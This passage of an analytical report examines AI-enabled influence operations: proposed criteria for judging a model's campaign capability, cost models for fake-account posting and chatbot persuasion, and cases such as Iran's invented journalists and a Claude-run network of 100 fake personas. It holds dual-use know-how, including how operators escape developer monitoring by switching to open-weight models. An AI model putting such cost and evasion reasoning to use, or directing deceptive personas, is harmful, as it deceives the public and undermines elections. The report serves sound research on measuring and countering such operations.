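Anthropic's first tier refers to "multiple sophisticated actors", but the company doesn't define "sophisticated" in its system card. Good writing is a poor criterion, because GPT-3 came close to matching real propaganda but could not have run an operation. The word is more useful if it describes how well someone runs an operation, with the effect on people's opinions measured separately. By that standard, the Internet Research Agency was sophisticated whether or not it changed any votes, because it had shifts, quotas, market research and a network of unwitting helpers.

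Anthropic's Tier 2 combines the ability to run a campaign with the effect on people, which is part of why a near-perfect score led to an inconclusive verdict. With separate criteria, the company could have reported that Mythos 5.1 runs a simulated campaign very well and that its effect on people is unknown.

A tester could call an operation sophisticated if it meets five criteria:

- Scope: given only a goal, such as stopping the dam, the model completes every stage from choosing an audience to measuring the results. The tester doesn't supply the personas or the message.
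- Human work: the tester records every hour that people spend on the campaign and compares the total with what a team without the model needs for the same campaign. Anthropic's limit of 10% would work here if it meant a tenth of those hours.
- Consistency: the personas keep their biographies, opinions and ways of writing for several weeks. People who read all their posts and look for contradictions find few, and can't tell that the personas have a common author.
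- Survival: the tester mixes the accounts with genuine ones and gives investigators the data that a platform would have. Most of the accounts must still be undetected when the campaign ends.
- Adaptation: the tester closes some accounts and introduces news that undermines the message, such as a new study showing that the dam is safer than people thought. The model changes its plan without help.

The exact limits are a matter of judgement, but a developer can set and publish them before the test. Platforms would have to help with the survival test, since outsiders don't know all the signals platforms use to find fake accounts. A company could run the test with recorded data and volunteers on a closed network, without exposing the public to fake accounts.

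Mythos 5.1 has strong results on adaptation, at least against simulated bans and posting limits, and its high scores suggest that it would do well on scope. Anthropic's test provides the least evidence on survival, which is the most important criterion for a covert operation because a model that does everything else well is of little use if the platform removes its accounts in the first week.

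## What does an influence operation cost with and without a model?

A language model can cut the cost of writing an operation's posts by about two-thirds, and by much more if nobody checks them. It saves far less when an operator pays to approach people and persuade them in conversation, because the operator then spends most of the money finding people who will talk.

### What past operations spent

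Few reliable budgets for influence operations exist. *Criminal Complaint* (Holt, 2018) gives the most detailed one. In it, an FBI agent sought the arrest of Elena Khusyaynova, the alleged chief accountant of Project Lakhta, a Russian effort that included the Internet Research Agency. According to her records, the project spent about $12 million in 2016 and $12.2 million in 2017. These totals include work aimed at Russia, Ukraine and the European Union, so the part aimed at the United States cost less.

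The project's proposed budgets for the first half of 2018 came to more than $10 million. They included about $66,000 for advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, less than 1% of the total, and about $18,000 for bloggers and developing Twitter accounts. The project also paid for offices, proxy servers and activists.

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) cites a news report that the Internet Research Agency had a budget of $10 million and 600 employees in 2014. The agency set aside half the money for cash payments, which Musser takes to be mostly salaries. Musser also cites public contracts worth at least $60 million under which governments hired private firms to run influence operations between January 2019 and November 2020.

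These are small sums for a government, as the German Marshall Fund's *Target USA* notes about the 2017 budget. Russia could afford an operation like this without language models. Saving a few million dollars would matter more to a poorer group that could not afford such an operation before.

### Writing posts

Musser compares two ways of producing short posts. In one, people write everything. In the other, a language model writes drafts and a person approves, lightly edits or rejects each one. The comparison uses these variables:

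| Symbol | Meaning | Values Musser used |
|---|---|---|
| w | A worker's hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 |
| L | Posts a person can write per hour | 5 to 25 |
| α | How many times faster it is to check a draft than to write a post | 2 to 10 |
| c | What the model charges for one draft | $0.0006 to $0.024 |
| p | Share of drafts that are usable | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| P | Cost to the operator each time the model's developer catches them | Half an hour's to two hours' wages |
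| λ | Chance that the developer catches them on any one draft | Varied |

A post written by hand costs w/L. A draft from the model costs c, plus w/(αL) for the time someone spends checking it. Since only some drafts are usable, the operator has to divide this by p to get the cost of a usable post. Ignoring the risk of getting caught for now, the language model saves money if:

(w/(αL) + c) / p < w/L

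The model's price is so low that using it saves money essentially whenever α is greater than 1/p. If checking a draft is four times as fast as writing one (α = 4), the model saves money when more than a quarter of its drafts are usable (p > 1/4).

With the middle value of each range, a worker earns $5.47 an hour and writes 15 posts an hour, so each post costs about 36 cents. If the worker instead checks a model's drafts six times as fast as they write posts, each draft costs one cent to generate, and 75% of the drafts are usable, a post costs about 9 cents.

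Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from the ranges rather than relying on the middle values. On average, a handwritten post cost 44 cents, and a language model became worthwhile once 25% of its drafts were usable (95% interval: 12–51%). With 75% usable, an operator would save about $3 million over ten million posts, though the interval runs from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

The wages and quotas come from job advertisements and news reports about Russian operations, so they may not apply elsewhere. The figures for checking speed are probably the weakest, because Musser took them from studies of programmers using AI to write code. They also account for most of the uncertainty about the break-even point.

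Ten million posts is a realistic number for a government. Musser estimates from the size of the data files Twitter released that operations linked to Serbia and Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million tweets by December 2021. But some of these operations were already heavily automated. For example, many of the Saudi tweets were Quran quotations posted automatically. A language model would improve such posts but wouldn't make them much cheaper.

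The calculation also covers only the cost of writing, and Musser notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than producing the content. If all $5 million of the cash in the Internet Research Agency's $10 million budget for 2014 had gone to writers, a two-thirds saving on their wages would have cut the budget to about $6.7 million. The agency would also have needed less office space, but it would still have had to pay for servers, accounts and managers.

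*Small models, big threats* (2026) estimates how much computing power a model would need to replicate past disinformation campaigns, treating each one as a series of generated posts. This is a reasonable way to measure the work a model would do, but it doesn't measure what the operation would cost.

### When the developer catches the operator

A company that runs a language model on its own servers can watch for misuse and ban accounts. Musser assumes that a banned operator opens a new account, which takes a worker between half an hour and two hours and costs $6.84 on average. This adds P × λ to the expected cost of each draft, where P is the cost of replacing the account and λ is the probability that a draft leads to a ban.

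If the operator's only alternative were writing posts by hand, a developer would need to catch about 4% of drafts to make the language model not worth using. Monitoring raises the operator's costs much less if the operator can switch to an open-weight model. If the best one produced usable drafts 90% as often as the developer's model, the operator would switch once the developer caught about 0.2% of drafts, and monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts.

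Operators have little reason to train a language model from scratch. In one of Musser's scenarios, an operator can adapt an open-weight model for $600 or build a somewhat better one for $4.6 million. Building one pays off only after about 410 million posts.

Musser's penalty is probably too low if the developer tells a social media platform which accounts are posting the drafts. The operator could then lose those accounts and their followers, which take much longer to replace than a chatbot login.

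### Falling prices

Musser's prices are out of date. In 2023 OpenAI charged $0.00006 per token (a piece of text, usually shorter than a word) for GPT-4, or about a quarter of a cent for a 40-token post. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark has fallen 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

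At that rate, a given level of performance would become about 2,200 times cheaper in three years. But Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, and that two years later they fall only about 4.7-fold a year. Even at this slower rate, the price would fall about a hundredfold in three years. Other estimates vary a lot. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, which published Roodman and Bye's work, found that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions had fallen 40-fold a year. All these figures come from benchmarks in subjects such as science and mathematics, so they are only a rough guide to the price of writing propaganda.

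The exact price of a draft makes little difference to the cost of a usable post. In the example with the middle values, cutting that price a hundredfold lowers the cost from 9.4 cents to 8.1 cents. A free model would also leave it at 8.1 cents, because the remaining cost is the wage of the person checking the drafts.

An operator can save more money with a better model than with a cheaper one. If every draft were usable and a person checked only one in ten, a post would cost about 0.6 cents in wages. With no checking, the operator would pay only for the model. Musser thought in 2023 that most operators would want a person to approve each post, except when the goal was to distract people and quality hardly mattered. That assumption is harder to defend now that Anthropic's models can run simulated campaigns.

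### Persuading a voter

The cost of a post doesn't measure the cost of changing someone's mind. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tried to estimate the cost of persuasion, including the cost of getting people to talk to a chatbot.

They began with two survey experiments involving 10,417 people. In the first, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a three-minute video of a teacher argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. The second compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The chatbots and the videos were about equally persuasive. In the first experiment, both raised support for the immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks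 later. It made no difference whether the chatbot said it was an AI or a human.

Chen and colleagues then compared three ways of recruiting people to talk to. They ran one advertisement on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat and another offering $1 for a conversation, and they calculated the price of recruiting through Prolific. They divided the cost of a conversation by the 5-point lasting effect to get the cost per persuaded voter.

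| Method | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement, $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement, no chatbot | None | $100 |

The language model cost about 5 cents per conversation. In the first row, the other $3.63 went on advertising.

The comparison with YouTube is much less secure than it appears in the table. Chen and colleagues assumed that an advertisement costs 5 cents per view. They also assumed that only 1% of its effect in the survey would remain in real life, where people pay less attention, but they made no such reduction for the chatbot. The 1% was the lowest answer from 12 experts, whose median answer was 14%. They chose it because real campaigns often have very small effects and experts tend to be overconfident.

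With the median answer, the YouTube advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot. If the chatbot's effect also shrank to 14% of its original size, the $74 in the first row would become about $526. The experiment is good evidence about what conversations cost, but it doesn't establish that chatbots persuade voters more cheaply than advertisements do.

An operator would also struggle to reach enough people. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement that offered payment, and only 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would gain about 57,000 votes at the same response rate. They suspect this estimate is too high, because a university placed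 the advertisement and people tend to respond better to universities than to other senders.

Newer models are more persuasive, which lowers the cost. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that four models from 2025 raised support for the same immigration policy by 20 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. If the same proportion of this effect lasted, the $74 would fall to just under $50. But the researchers measured opinions only right after the conversations, so they could not tell how much would last.

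### A worked example

A simple formula shows which costs matter most. Let a be the cost of approaching one person, q the share of those people who start a conversation, m the cost of the conversation itself, and e the share of conversations that change someone's mind. Then:

Cost per changed mind = (a + qm) / (qe)

Suppose a government wants to turn voters in a neighbouring country against a dam. The figures in this example are invented. The government spends $0.50 to approach each person, including the cost of advertising and of any fake accounts the platform closes. One person in twenty replies (q = 0.05), a conversation with the model costs 5 cents (m = $0.05), and one conversation in twenty changes someone's mind (e = 0.05).

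If the operator approaches 1,000 people, it spends $500 and gets 50 conversations. The model adds $2.50 to the cost. On average, 2.5 people change their minds, at a cost of $201 each. With a free model, the cost would be $200 each.

The language model doesn't save much compared with a human either. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation took a median of 14 minutes, which would cost about $1.28 at Musser's middle wage. If humans were as persuasive as the model, the operator would pay about $226 per changed mind, so the model would save 11%. It would save more compared with skilled people. The laypeople Hackenburg and colleagues selected in a tournament earned bonuses of about £8 per conversation, and at $10 per conversation, the cost per changed mind would be $400.

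*Tailored Truths* (2025) puts the model's cost for a 15-minute debate at less than half a cent. Even a person earning $0.50 to $0.80 an hour would cost 28 to 45 times as much. But in the dam example, cutting m from 5 cents to half a cent would save the operator less than a dollar per changed mind.

The next table shows the cost per changed mind for other values of q and e, with a fixed at $0.50 and m at $0.05.

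| Share who converse (q) | e = 2% | e = 5% | e = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2,503 | $1,001 | $250 |
| 5% | $503 | $201 | $50 |
| 20% | $128 | $51 | $13 |
| 50% | $53 | $21 | $5 |

Getting four times as many people to talk saves about as much as making the model four times as persuasive. But an operator might not manage both at once. People who reply to a stranger's message about a dam may be unusually interested in the dam and hard to persuade, while people who talk only because someone pays them may quickly forget the arguments.

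A company that secretly steered its own popular chatbot would pay almost nothing to reach people. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested such steering with 3,160 people who used a chatbot the researchers had built. For some, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

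The topic came up less often than the researchers expected. After five weeks, only a third of these users had encountered it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the site. By the end of the eight weeks, 40% hadn't encountered it, even though the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. The hidden persuasion changed support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero, while one open conversation changed it by 21 points. An operator who hides the argument to reach an audience cheaply may therefore lose most of the effect.

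An operation can also find people through cheap posts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each post reaches 1,000 readers and that one reader in 10,000 starts a conversation. With e still at 5%, changing one mind costs about $98 if people write the posts at 36 cents each and hold the conversations at Musser's middle wage. It costs $17 if a language model does both, at 8 cents per post and 5 cents per conversation.

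The language model saves so much here because labour is now the main cost of approaching people. But the example assumes that the accounts already have an audience. If the operator has to buy followers or keep replacing banned accounts, most of that advantage could disappear.

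## How have real influence operations used AI?

People who run influence operations mostly use language models to write, edit and do office work. Most of the operations that AI companies have exposed reached few people. The more successful ones reached audiences that someone else had already built, such as a news site's readers or an influencer's followers.

### Measuring how far an operation spreads

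Investigators can often see how far an operation's material travelled, but they can rarely find out whether it changed anyone's mind. In 2020, Ben Nimmo, who has since investigated influence operations at Meta and OpenAI, published the Breakout Scale to measure how far such material spreads. On this scale, an operation "breaks out" when people unconnected to it spread its material in new communities.

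| Category | How far the material has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | It stays in one community on one platform |
| 2 | It reaches other communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without breaking out on any of them |
| 3 | It breaks out in several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Media outside the social platforms pick it up |
| 5 | Celebrities or other very prominent people amplify it |
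| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, such as violence |

None of the five operations that OpenAI exposed in May 2024 rated above category 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). In early 2025, OpenAI placed an Iranian operation at the low end of category 2. The operation's X account had 157 followers and followed 895 accounts. A Chinese operation spread false claims about leaked ChatGPT user data. OpenAI placed it in category 1 because it used a single platform and hardly anyone responded.

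The categories describe the route that material takes more than the size of its audience, so a post that a million people see on one platform can rank below an article in a small newspaper.

### Iran's invented journalists

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that appeared to originate in Iran. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the operation "Bogus Bylines". Its operators invented seven Western journalists and pitched articles to real online publications under their names. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that roughly a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under these names.

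The operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles, prepare pitches to editors, draft internal reports and write batches of social media comments in English and Persian. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the articles "looked and felt and read authentic" enough for legitimate outlets to publish them (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

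The number of articles is small for an operation that used a language model. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), the earliest appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026. The operation therefore averaged fewer than seven articles a month, or about one per invented journalist, which one freelancer could write without AI. ChatGPT probably helped more with quality than with volume, by letting people who worked in Persian produce English that an editor would accept.

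The comments got few likes, views or replies, which puts that part of the operation in category 2 at most. The articles fit category 4 because real publications ran them, although the outlets were small and medium-sized and the operators placed the articles by writing to editors. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but most followers of a page never see a given post. OpenAI did not name any of the outlets or report how many people read the articles.

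Some of the evidence against the journalists was public, and an editor who looked up "Ervin B. Hoskins" might have noticed it. He claimed to be an American freelance writer, but X's account information showed that he connected through an Android app in West Asia, and Instagram's showed that his account was based in Iran.

### A Russian think tank with real employees

In the same report, OpenAI described a Russian operation in Latin America, which it called "Dark Clark". The operators set up a research organisation, the Social Research Center, that supposedly studied the Indian diaspora in the region. They ran it through an invented identity and hired local people, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operation mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation, but some of the activity also seemed meant to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

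OpenAI considered this the most complex front identity it had disrupted in two and a half years. Yet the employees seem to have produced most of the center's original content themselves. ChatGPT helped to set up the center, forge supposedly leaked documents and write scripts for fake audio recordings. Some of these forgeries circulated online, and at least some of the false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. This suggests category 4. It would be category 6 only if a denial counts as a policy response, and that definition seems too broad.

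The evidence pointed to an organisation known as Politology or La Compania. Reporters have described it as a successor to the operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late businessman who financed the Internet Research Agency. The agency had used unwitting Americans in the same way. OpenAI was struck by how closely the Russian and Iranian operations resembled complex operations from before the age of AI.

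Neither case shows that AI made an operation cheap. The Russians still had local staff, and someone in Iran still had to build relationships with editors. OpenAI's account does not include the budgets or working hours needed to work out how much the model saved.

### A hundred accounts for hire

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operator that used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Anthropic thought the clients' political messages looked like those of state campaigns but could not confirm that any government was involved.

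Claude wrote the replies, created a persona for each account and kept it consistent across platforms. It also wrote prompts for image generators and assessed the pictures they produced. Claude also decided what the accounts should do, which was new. It chose whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a real user's post, depending on what the client wanted.

This takes over some of the judgement that Internet Research Agency employees exercised. At the agency's quota of ten Twitter accounts per person, a hundred accounts would have needed about ten people. Anthropic does not report how many people ran the newer operation, and there may have been several. The case is also an early one. Anthropic published it in April 2025, a year before the first results from its simulated campaigns.

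To find the operator, Anthropic used classifiers that flag suspicious requests and answers, and tools that summarise many conversations so analysts can look for patterns. Summaries help because thousands of requests about the same hundred personas look suspicious even if each request is innocuous.

The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but liking a stranger's post counts as engagement even if the stranger never notices. None of the operation's content went viral, and the operator preferred to promote moderate political views over a long period. Category 2 is the safest rating, because Anthropic reports no evidence that real users on both platforms passed the operation's messages on to other communities, which would place it in category 3.

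This case is closer than the others to the AI swarms that Schroeder and colleagues warn about, since its personas lasted and a model directed them. But it is weak evidence that a swarm can manufacture a consensus, because nobody measured what the real users came to believe.

### Storm-1516 and the site that switched to AI

Storm-1516 is a Russian campaign that specialises in invented scandals. In an interview in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Linvill describes how the campaign launders a story in three steps. The operators make the story up and put it online. Influencers who work with the campaign then introduce it to communities that would like it to be true. Finally, ordinary users repeat it without knowing where it came from. Some of these stories, such as one about Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky's wife shopping at Cartier,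 have taken up a noticeable share of the conversation about him on X.

The best evidence of what AI changes for a real propagandist comes from DCWeekly.org, a website linked to the campaign. It looked like an American news site until BBC journalists and Clemson researchers exposed it in December 2023. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined 22,889 of its articles. The site mostly copied articles from right-leaning American outlets until 20 September 2023, after which it generally used a language model to rewrite them.

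ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* reports that the site's output roughly doubled. ScienceBlog and Dolan both report that the articles remained as persuasive as before. The operators could also draw on a wider range of sources, because the model could change an article's tone and emphasis to suit them.

A before-and-after comparison of a single site cannot rule out other causes, since the operators might have hired more people or received more money in the same months. Still, the change in the articles themselves is hard to explain without the model.

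The findings also don't quite match Musser's comparison of handwritten and AI-written posts, because DCWeekly had been copying its articles, which costs almost nothing. Unlike copying, the model let the operators slant any article they chose, including one from an outlet that disagreed with them. The finding on persuasiveness is also more impressive because many of the copied articles were presumably written by professional journalists.

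Publishing more did not by itself bring the site more readers. Wack and colleagues studied how much the site published and how its articles affected readers. Storm-1516 relies on influencers to reach an audience.

### The fake video of James Talarico

Storm-1516 used the same method in the 2026 US midterm elections. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of sexually assaulting a pupil. Talarico had taught at a middle school in San Antonio from 2011 to 2013. The account used the name of a real former pupil, who told Lead Stories that he was not the man in the video and that Talarico had never abused him (*FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee*, 2026).

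The former pupil called the video "very bad AI". The lips did not quite match the sound, the voice was monotonous, and the man's body and the background hardly moved. A detection tool rated both clips in the post as more than 99% likely to be AI-generated.

The video spread despite its poor quality. Shalev (2026), in *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico*, reports that the account that posted it was created in September and first used a month later. Fifteen bots shared the video at once, and then a right-wing account with 185,000 followers picked it up. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* puts its audience at more than 850,000 in the first day, before X suspended the account that had posted it. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, attributed the video with high confidence to Storm-1516, a group that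 had spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota, during the 2024 election.

The visible parts of this operation were cheap. It needed a short video, one account that looked a few weeks old and fifteen bots. The cost of the group's contacts and experience is harder to estimate, and a newcomer with the same video might have failed.

### When chatbots repeat the story

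Almost a day after the video appeared, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, as did AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results. The sources that AI Overview cited did not mention the matter.

The usual explanation is a data void, meaning a subject on which little reliable information exists yet. A chatbot that searches the web for an hours-old rumour may find only what the people spreading it have published. Search engines have had the same problem for years. Nobody knows whether Storm-1516 was trying to influence the chatbots or simply benefited from them.

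The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that chatbots help such a story reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. The evidence for this is thin. NewsGuard's test shows what the tools answered but not how many people asked, and anyone who asked about an accusation against Talarico had probably heard of it already. For those people, the chatbot made the story more credible. This could be worse than seeing one more post, because they were trying to check the story and got a false confirmation.

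The Breakout Scale has no category for this. Nimmo designed it before chatbots became a common source of news. On X alone, the video fits category 2, because it spread from the operation's own accounts to a large outside audience on one platform. It would reach category 4 if news reports exposing it as fake count as media pickup.

Chatbots are better at debunking older falsehoods. NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did so more reliably than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled in June. Every chatbot identified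 the false premise, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. The results were published in late August, when reporters had already had weeks to establish what happened.

Some propagandists deliberately target chatbots. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) describes research into Russian efforts to do this by CASM Technology, a British laboratory. Chatbots cited falsehoods from a propaganda group as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries. That proportion depends heavily on which questions the researchers chose, so the rate in ordinary use may differ. News companies may be making the problem worse, since many of them block AI companies from collecting their articles, while propaganda sites have an incentive to allow it.

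### The 2026 midterms

In mid-October, people familiar with US intelligence told Drozdiak that Russia had been the most aggressive foreign actor around the midterms, with China and Iran also active. The Russians tried to discredit individual lawmakers who had supported Ukraine. The Chinese focused on races that mattered for policy towards China, and the Iranians tried to undermine trust in the electoral system as a whole. The officials had seen no evidence of foreign attempts to interfere with voting infrastructure or vote counts.

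US officials feared that foreign governments would use ChatGPT or Claude to plan campaigns against the midterms, as they had done elsewhere, but it was not clear that anyone was doing so. In September, for example, Anthropic had reported disabling accounts that used Claude to produce material for Russian state media, including invented claims about Moldova's president before that country's 2025 election. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to generate some comments about US politics, but most of their operation was about the war.

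Earlier in the year, China-linked accounts also joined an American political argument about data centres, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). Their operators posed as invented people, including Chinese immigrants. They used ChatGPT to write posts and to produce code for automating logins and managing interactions on several platforms. OpenAI found no meaningful spread to a wider audience.

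Jackson and Hendrix mention that X has also taken down a network of 200,000 accounts. A network's size is a poor guide to its influence. The network that Anthropic exposed had about 100 accounts and interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, while the Talarico video got most of its audience through a handful of accounts. Hundreds of thousands of accounts can follow and like only one another without any voter noticing them. The size of the network X removed also doesn't show that a language model was involved, since people ran large automated networks long before such models existed.

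Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested how popular chatbots handled election falsehoods between February and August. The chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about voting, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. In further tests in October, the chatbots still produced fake election images. A voter who asked a chatbot whether the Talarico video was real might therefore have got no useful answer, even without a data void.

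The Trump administration had closed two of the offices that used to track such campaigns, the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the Foreign Malign Influence Center, arguing that their work curtailed free speech. As a result, the public record of the midterms relies more on companies, universities and journalists than the record of earlier elections does, and it may be missing operations the two offices would have found.

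### What the record leaves out

AI companies can see little of an influence operation beyond the use of their own products. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI found evidence of only one ChatGPT account in a Chinese influence operation. The user had uploaded work reports that described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese models. The user also asked for help with a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later requests suggested that the campaign had gone ahead. If this person had not used ChatGPT to edit reports, OpenAI would probably have known nothing about the operation.

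Many operators also use models from several companies. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian group that came back after OpenAI exposed it the year before. The group used other companies' tools to make videos for YouTube. Each company sees only part of such an operation and may underestimate the whole.

When an operator runs an open-weight model privately, the developer has no record of its use. Outside researchers may still find the posts, but they can't see the instructions given to the model, and often can't tell which model wrote the posts or how many people were involved. The most secretive operators have the best reason to use such models, so the published cases probably overrepresent careless operators. This weakens any argument that monitoring makes a capability threshold unnecessary.

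Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic selected its 2025 cases because they "clearly illustrate emerging trends", so they are not a random sample. A company has more reason to announce an operation it stopped before many people saw it than one its model helped to succeed. However, OpenAI did publish the Iranian case, in which the operators had placed articles for more than a year.

Outside the AI companies, Graphika studied nine established operations, including Chinese and Russian ones, and found that all of them had increasingly adopted generative AI. NBC News' *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025) reports that the results were often bad. This suggests that the weak performance described in company reports does not just reflect what companies choose to reveal. But Graphika could only study operations that were already known.

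University researchers have also found operations that no AI company had announced. After spotting a network that used AI to call for the overthrow of Iran's government, Linvill reported it to Citizen Lab (2025), a research group at the University of Toronto. The network timed its posts to coincide closely with Israeli air strikes on Evin Prison in Tehran, a pattern visible to anyone who collects the posts, whichever model produced them.

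OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation in which some posts from a single AI-written batch got tens of thousands of views and others got almost none. The same model wrote all of them, so the difference probably came from the accounts that posted them. If a few accounts with large followings bring in most of the views, an investigator who misses those accounts will badly underestimate the operation's reach.

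## Do influence operations change what the public thinks and does?

Researchers have looked for effects of online influence operations on votes and political opinions and have so far found none. They did find that one Russian campaign changed what people discussed and searched for, usually for a week or two at a time. None of these studies covers an operation that used chatbots to hold long conversations with voters, so predictions about the effect of such an operation have to rely on laboratory experiments, ordinary election campaigns and older operations.

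### What election campaigns achieve

Ordinary campaigns are a useful comparison because they work openly and often let researchers measure the results. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new studies. In most of these, a real campaign contacted a random group of voters by mail, by phone, through advertisements or at the door, and researchers compared those voters' choices with the choices of voters it had not contacted.

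In the earlier studies, campaign contact during the last two months of a US general election raised support for a candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). A campaign therefore probably wins over about one in 800 of the voters it contacts, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading.

Earlier evidence on face-to-face conversations was imprecise, so Kalla and Broockman ran new experiments with Working America, a canvassing organisation. Canvassers knocked on the doors of voters who had already filled in a survey. People who answered heard either a political pitch or a placebo message, and both groups later filled in another survey. This design compares only people who opened the door, so it measures the effect of the conversation itself. With the new studies included, personal contact close to a general election had an average effect of 0.58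 points (−0.50 to 1.66).

Bad canvassing doesn't explain this. Before the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points. In August 2016, its canvassers raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio by about 6 points, but the effect had disappeared by election day. When they used the same approach closer to the election, it had no detectable effect even at first. Kalla and Broockman argue that by then voters have heard both sides, and most can simply follow the party label.

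Campaign contact works better when voters can't choose by party label. It moved people by an average of 3.2 points (1.4 to 5.0) on ballot measures and 4.5 points in primaries, though the estimate for primaries is much less certain. Careful targeting may also help. Kalla and Broockman's *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017) reports that Working America used early experiments to find persuadable voters. In one state, this gained 5.6 more presidential votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition, though that estimate comes from a weaker design than the experiments.

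An operator who wants to stop a dam would therefore have a better chance in a referendum on the dam than in a general election between parties for and against it.

These results are very different from the 13.9-point shift in opinion that models produced in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Part of the gap comes from what the researchers measured and when. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about policies minutes after the conversation, while researchers in most of the field experiments asked about candidates, often days or weeks later. A general election is also about the hardest setting for persuasion, and many influence operations have easier aims.

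### Russian accounts in the 2016 election

The best study of the Internet Research Agency's effect on voters is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). It used a survey of 1,496 American Twitter users, who answered questions in April 2016 and just before the election, and later reported how they had voted. The researchers collected every post made over eight months by the accounts these people followed, 1.2 billion in all, and looked for those from accounts that Twitter had linked to foreign governments.

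Extrapolating from the survey, Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the agency's posts. But 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many of these posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. Most people received the posts through retweets by ordinary accounts they followed.

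The agency also had a lot of competition. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 posts a day from Russian accounts, 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news media. The typical user's feed contained none from Russian accounts.

Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more exposure changed their views differently from people with less. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and people's positions on eight issues, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or how they voted. They estimate that exposure changed the vote for Donald Trump by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

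### What the null result leaves open

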